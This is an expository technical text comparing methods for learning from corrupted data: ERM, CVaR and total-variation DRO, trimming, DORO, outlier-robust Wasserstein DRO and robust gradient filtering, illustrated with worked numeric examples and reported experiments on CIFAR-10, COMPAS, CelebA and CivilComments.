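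Bennouna and colleagues trained on 70% of the data and validated on the other 30%, trying 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for both α and ε. These values include the true share of wrong labels and the true size of the shifts, both 0.1. In practice, a learner's list would rarely include the true values. Even with this advantage, validation could select a poor setting. Total-variation DRO with α = 0 is the same as ERM, yet its selected models had an error of 40.8% on shifted test images, compared with 35.4% for ERM.

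The validation data came from the damaged training set, so some of its labels were wrong too. This does little harm when the label changes are random. If 10% of labels change at random to one of the nine other classes, a classifier with true error rate e has an expected error rate of 0.1 + 0.889e on the validation data. True error rates of 25.3% and 28.8% become 32.5% and 35.6%, so the better model still tends to have the lower validation error. But if annotators consistently confuse two classes, a model that makes the same mistake gets a lower validation error for it.

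Noise in the inputs is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, noise adds 1 or −1 to clean inputs of 2 and −2. The expected loss on noisy validation data is 3.20 for the ERM slope of 1.6, 3.56 for adversarial training's slope of 1.33, and 4.00 for the correct slope of 2, so validation ranks the correct model last. If the sensor instead always reads one unit too close to zero, validation selects a slope of 4, twice the correct value.

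Validation on damaged data measures loss under the observed distribution, as ERM does. It can detect overfitting to a small sample, but it can't show whether a model has learned from damage that the training and validation data share. As the dataset grows, such validation will tend to favour settings with little or no protection.

Even rare junk readings can distort the comparison. Suppose 99 of 100 validation readings are close to 20 and the last is 3,000. If an unbiased model raises all its predictions by one unit, its mean squared loss on the good readings rises by about 1, but the junk reading's contribution to the overall mean falls by about 60. The shifted model therefore has the lower validation loss, even though it is less accurate on the good readings.

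A small set of clean validation data, such as readings from a few sensors placed next to a reference station, avoids these problems but may be too small to distinguish similar settings. With 500 points and an error rate near 25%, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, more than half the difference between total-variation DRO and ERM in the label experiment. Where clean data are that scarce, the learner can set ε from the instrument's specified accuracy and base α on how often two counters in the same box disagree by more than their noise allows. Faults that affect both counters in the same way don't make them disagree, so α should be somewhat higher.

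## Giving high-loss points more weight or discarding them

Under addition and replacement, the sorted objective leaves out the lowest losses and keeps the highest. If damaged points have high losses, training then gives them the most weight. Robust statistics, in the tradition of John Tukey and Peter Huber, instead reduces the influence of points that fit badly. Li and colleagues therefore call DRO with CVaR the opposite of robust estimation from contaminated data.

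### One outlier among five readings

Suppose five readings are 8, 10, 11, 11 and 60. One of them is junk and the others are exact. The goal is to find a single number with a low mean squared loss on the four good readings.

ERM selects the mean, 20. A trimmed mean leaves out the reading that fits worst, the 60, and gives 10. CVaR with α = 0.2 leaves out the reading that fits best, one of the 11s, and gives 22.25, the mean of the other four.

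| Method | Prediction | Loss if the 60 is junk | Loss if one of the 11s is junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 10 | 1.5 | 626.3 |
| ERM | 20 | 101.5 | 481.3 |
| CVaR | 22.25 | 151.6 | 476.2 |

The CVaR model's predicted loss of 476.2 is a valid upper bound whichever reading is junk. The trimmed mean's loss of 1.5 on the four readings it keeps is far too low if the 60 is genuine. But if the 60 is junk, the CVaR model's prediction of 22.25 has about a hundred times the loss of the trimmed mean. Bennouna and Van Parys acknowledge that an out-of-sample guarantee does not by itself ensure good decisions.

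Most of the harm in this example already occurs under ERM, and CVaR adds only a little. In general, CVaR multiplies the weight of the points it keeps by 1/(1−α). If 5% of the data is junk with the highest losses, a budget of 5% raises the junk's share of the total weight from 5% to 5.3%. If CVaR instead averages only the worst 10% of losses, the junk gets half the total weight. The objection is therefore much stronger against CVaR over a small tail than against CVaR with a small contamination budget. Under replacement, the term αM can add a further pull towards extreme values.

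The result also depends on the loss function. With absolute loss, a prediction of 11 minimises all three objectives, because the gradient from the 60 is no larger than the gradient from any other reading. This protects against extreme targets but not against extreme inputs. In a linear model, the gradient of |θ·x − y| with respect to θ is x or −x, so a corrupted point with a huge x still has a huge influence.

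### When a high loss is evidence of junk

The argument for discarding high-loss points assumes both that corrupted points have high losses and that any point with a high loss is corrupted. Bennouna and Van Parys dispute the second assumption in Remark 2.5. They assume nothing about the clean distribution, so the 60 may be genuine but rare, and one of the 11s may be the corrupted reading. If so, discarding the 60 would remove the most informative reading. In their setting, the term "statistical outlier" has no meaning, and only the pessimistic bound is safe. They accept that identifying outliers is sound if the clean data are known to be normally distributed or to have bounded variance, for example.

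In the example, if the 60 is genuine, the variance of the good readings is at least 456. A learner who knows that this variance is at most 100 can conclude that the 60 is junk.

Bounded variance also limits what a wrong deletion can cost. Suppose we remove a share ε of a distribution with variance σ², and the mean of the rest differs from the original mean by m. The removed part must then lie on the other side of the original mean, at an average distance of (1−ε)m/ε. Together, the two parts contribute at least

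(1−ε)m² + ε · ((1−ε)m/ε)² = (1−ε)m²/ε

to the variance, so m is at most σ√(ε/(1−ε)). Removing any 5% of the data moves the mean by at most 0.23 standard deviations.

Some ambiguity remains even then. Suppose 95% of readings are 0 and 5% are 4.59. If all are genuine, the variance is 1 and the mean is 0.23. If the 5% are junk, the clean mean is 0. Both cases produce the same data, so no method can be within 0.11 of the right answer in both. If a fraction ε of the readings may be junk, an error of order √ε is therefore the best any method can guarantee from bounded variance alone.

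### Dropping the highest losses before averaging the tail

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) combines the two responses, discarding some high-loss points and giving others more weight. The goal is a classifier that works for the worst-off group without knowing who belongs to which group. CVaR is the mean loss over the tail of highest-loss points, and if that tail is no larger than the smallest group, CVaR is an upper bound on every group's mean loss. But corrupted points also tend to fall in this tail.

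They demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Two forms of DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. They then trained with ERM, removed the 200 training points with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 points were gone. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO again became much worse, while ERM became only slightly worse. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, total-variation DRO did better than ERM with wrong labels, but its budget was at most 0.2, so it never concentrated on a small tail.

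DORO sorts the losses in each minibatch, drops the highest fraction ε, and applies DRO to the rest. With 1,000 points, ε = 1% and a tail of 10%, the CVaR version drops the ten highest losses and averages the next 99, which are 10% of the remaining 990. Dropping the highest losses allows for corrupted points, and averaging over the tail protects small groups.

If the mean square of the clean losses is at most σ², the model that minimizes the DORO objective has a CVaR on the clean distribution within order σ√ε of the best possible. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. Li and colleagues state the bound on the error as 4σ√ε divided by the size of the tail, so the guarantee is much weaker for small tails. With ε = 1%, the bound is 0.4σ when the tail is the whole distribution and 4σ when it is the worst 10%.

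Zhai and colleagues also tested DORO on CelebA, a set of face photographs in which the task was to recognise blond hair, and on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which it was to recognise toxic ones. They added no junk to either. The accuracies were:

| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0% | 53.9% | 92.0% | 64.6% |
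| CVaR | 82.8% | 66.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| DORO with CVaR | 92.9% | 72.2% | 90.5% | 68.0% |

On CelebA, DORO recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost and also did better than CVaR on the worst group. The improvement was less consistent than the paper claims. With a form of DRO based on the χ² divergence, DORO lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 83.9% to 82.2%. For all the methods, the researchers selected models using validation data with group labels, which a learner may not have. None of the strategies they tried for selecting models without group labels was satisfactory.

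### Junk with a low loss

The first premise, that junk has high losses, can also fail. Li and colleagues give a counterexample for the simplest case of DORO's algorithm, in which the task is to estimate a mean and the tail is every point left after trimming.

The clean points follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and all the junk lies at distance √d from the origin along the first axis. Nearly every clean point is also about √d from the origin, so distance from the origin doesn't distinguish the junk. With d = 1,000 and 10% junk, the mean of all the data is 3.2 units from the true mean. Measured from that starting estimate, the squared loss is about 810 for the junk and about 1,010 for a typical clean point, so trimming the highest 10% of losses removes almost only clean points. The junk's share of the data rises to 11%, and the next estimate is about 3.5 units from the true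 mean.

In this example, trimming makes the estimate worse because it measures losses with a model that the junk has already distorted. DORO's theorem does not rule this out, since it concerns the model that minimises the objective, which the algorithm may not find.

### Pessimism about plausible distributions only

In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) still minimize the worst-case loss over possible clean distributions, but they restrict the set of distributions. In their model, noise shifts the data by at most ρ on average, and an adversary then replaces a share ε of the data. The ambiguity set contains every distribution in a known class, such as those with bounded variance in every direction, that could have led to the observed data in this way.

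In the example with five readings, suppose the junk reading replaced a real one that could have been any number, and there is no other noise. Without a limit on the variance, the worst-case squared loss is infinite. If the variance of the five true values is at most 100, the 60 must be junk, and the value it replaced must lie between about −15 and 35. Predicting 10, the same as the trimmed mean, then gives the lowest worst-case loss, about 125. The learner gets a sensible prediction and a valid bound on the loss only because of the assumption about the variance.

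For the type-1 Wasserstein distance, Nietert and colleagues assume that the variance is at most 1 in every direction and that the best model's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. The trained model's expected loss on clean data then exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

L · (ρ + √(dε)),

where d is the dimension of the data. With d = 100 and 1% junk, √(dε) is 1. If the clean distribution has tails as light as a normal distribution's, the corresponding term is only about 0.1. When the loss depends on only k linear features of the data, k takes the place of d in their bounds.

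Li and colleagues object that as ρ approaches zero, this method becomes CVaR plus a maximum-loss term, which is the formula for the replacement model, so it inherits that model's sensitivity to outliers. They regard the moment conditions as an aid to computation rather than part of the definition. But Nietert and colleagues include the class of clean distributions in the definition and say that such assumptions are necessary for meaningful guarantees. The objection is correct only if the class contains every distribution. With the variance limit in the example, the method still selects 10 when ρ is zero.

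### Estimating clean gradients

In the setting of Li and colleagues, an adversary sees the clean sample and replaces a share ε of it, and the trained model then has to work on any distribution within type-1 Wasserstein distance ρ of the clean one. They assume:

- a linear model whose loss is convex in the prediction and changes by at most ζ per unit of prediction, which allows absolute, hinge and logistic loss but not squared loss;
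- clean inputs with variance at most σ² in every direction;
- later shifts that affect only the inputs.

The targets may have any distribution. Under these conditions, the worst-case loss after training equals the clean expected loss plus ρζ‖θ‖, where ‖·‖ is the dual norm. The added term is an ordinary norm penalty, which leaves the problem of minimising the clean expected loss using corrupted data.

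The gradient of that average is the mean of βᵢxᵢ, where βᵢ is the slope of the loss at point i. The slopes are bounded, but one extreme input can still move the mean arbitrarily far. The algorithm therefore replaces the ordinary mean with a robust estimate:

1. Compute the weighted mean and covariance of the vectors βᵢxᵢ.
2. Find the direction in which they vary most.
3. Reduce the weight of the vectors that lie furthest from the mean in that direction.
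4. Repeat until the total weight has fallen by more than 2ε.

This filter works on the counterexample to DORO. The junk raises the variance along the first axis to about 91, compared with about 0.9 along every other axis. Along the first axis, the junk is much further from the mean than any clean point, so the filter removes it in the first round.

With a sample size of order d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, the trained model's worst-case loss is within order σζ√ε · ‖θ*‖ of the best possible, where d is the number of inputs, ε is the fraction of junk data and θ* is the best model. Cutting the junk from 4% to 1% halves this bound. The number of inputs affects the required sample size but is not a separate factor in the error bound.

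The guarantee does not cover small noise in every training input, because it assumes that the points the adversary leaves alone are exact. Li and colleagues cite a result by Pittas and Pensia for the simpler task of estimating a mean when an adversary corrupts some points and noise also shifts the data by an average of ρ. The error is then of order σ√ε + ρ.

### Optimistic and pessimistic objectives

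An optimistic objective uses the lowest expected loss over the ambiguity set, whereas DRO uses the highest. Trimming is optimistic because it evaluates each model on the possible clean distribution that gives it the lowest loss. Hanselle and colleagues, like Blanchet and co-authors, recommend optimism for damage that a learner might correct and pessimism for shifts after training.

Their exponential weighting of the data points can take either form. The pessimistic and optimistic values are

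τ · ln(average of e^(loss/τ)) and −τ · ln(average of e^(−loss/τ)).

With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9 and τ = 2, the mean is 3. The pessimistic value is 6.3 because it gives the outlier more weight. Changing the sign of τ gives the optimistic value, 1.6, which nearly ignores the outlier.

The same choice exists for labels. Suppose a classifier gives the observed class a probability of 0.9 and two other classes 0.08 and 0.02. Its ordinary cross-entropy loss is 0.11. If the learner allows up to 10% of the label's probability to be on other classes, the optimistic loss is 0, because the prediction is itself an acceptable label. The pessimistic loss is 0.49, found by putting that 10% on the least likely class.

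Hanselle and colleagues trained on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and tested on 19 kinds of image corruption. ERM had an error of 25.1%. Training against worst-case shifts of the inputs reduced it to 19.5% with settings chosen on clean images, while reweighting points by their loss gave 26.0%. When both the method and its settings were chosen using clean validation images, the best single choice had an error of 24.4%, so this procedure did not identify the most useful method. Using validation images with other kinds of corruption reduced the error to 16.7% for the best single method and 14.8% for combinations.

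The best method also depended on the task. One test used comparisons of chatbot replies, with a model trained on judgements of helpfulness and tested on judgements of harmlessness. Adding random noise to the inputs reduced the error from 49.0% to 38.8%, and worst-case shifts reduced it to 40.1%. The CIFAR-10 results concern protection against shifts after training, so they are weak evidence about how a learner should treat junk in the training data.

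### Facts that should decide between the strategies

Whether to discard a high-loss point or give it more weight depends mostly on how likely it is to be junk. In the example with five readings, suppose the junk is either the 60 or one of the 11s. The other four readings average 10 if the 60 is junk and 22.25 if an 11 is. Predicting the wrong one of these values adds 150 to the loss in either case, so the trimmed mean, 10, is better on average if the 60 is more likely to be the junk. A learner who puts that probability at 90% can do better than both by predicting 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 22.25 = 11.2.

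Evidence about this probability has to come from outside the losses, such as from a second counter in the same box or an inspection of a few suspicious sensors. A limit on the variance should come from reference instruments or past clean data, because a single reading of 3,000 can inflate the damaged sample's variance so much that the reading looks plausible.

The risk of trimming also depends on what causes the faults. If heavy smoke clogs sensors, the dirtiest sites are already under-represented, and discarding the remaining high readings makes the sample even less representative. Trimming is then risky even if most of the extreme readings are faulty.

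Before discarding points from data with many inputs, a learner should also check whether corrupted points could have ordinary losses, as in the counterexample to DORO. In that case, a filter based on variance is safer, provided that the clean data don't have similarly extreme variance in any direction.

The right strategy depends on what the learner needs. A learner who must state an upper bound on the model's loss needs the pessimistic value, unless a justified assumption about the clean data permits a lower one. If the goal is accurate prediction at typical sites, the learner should discard extreme readings when there is good evidence that they are faults.
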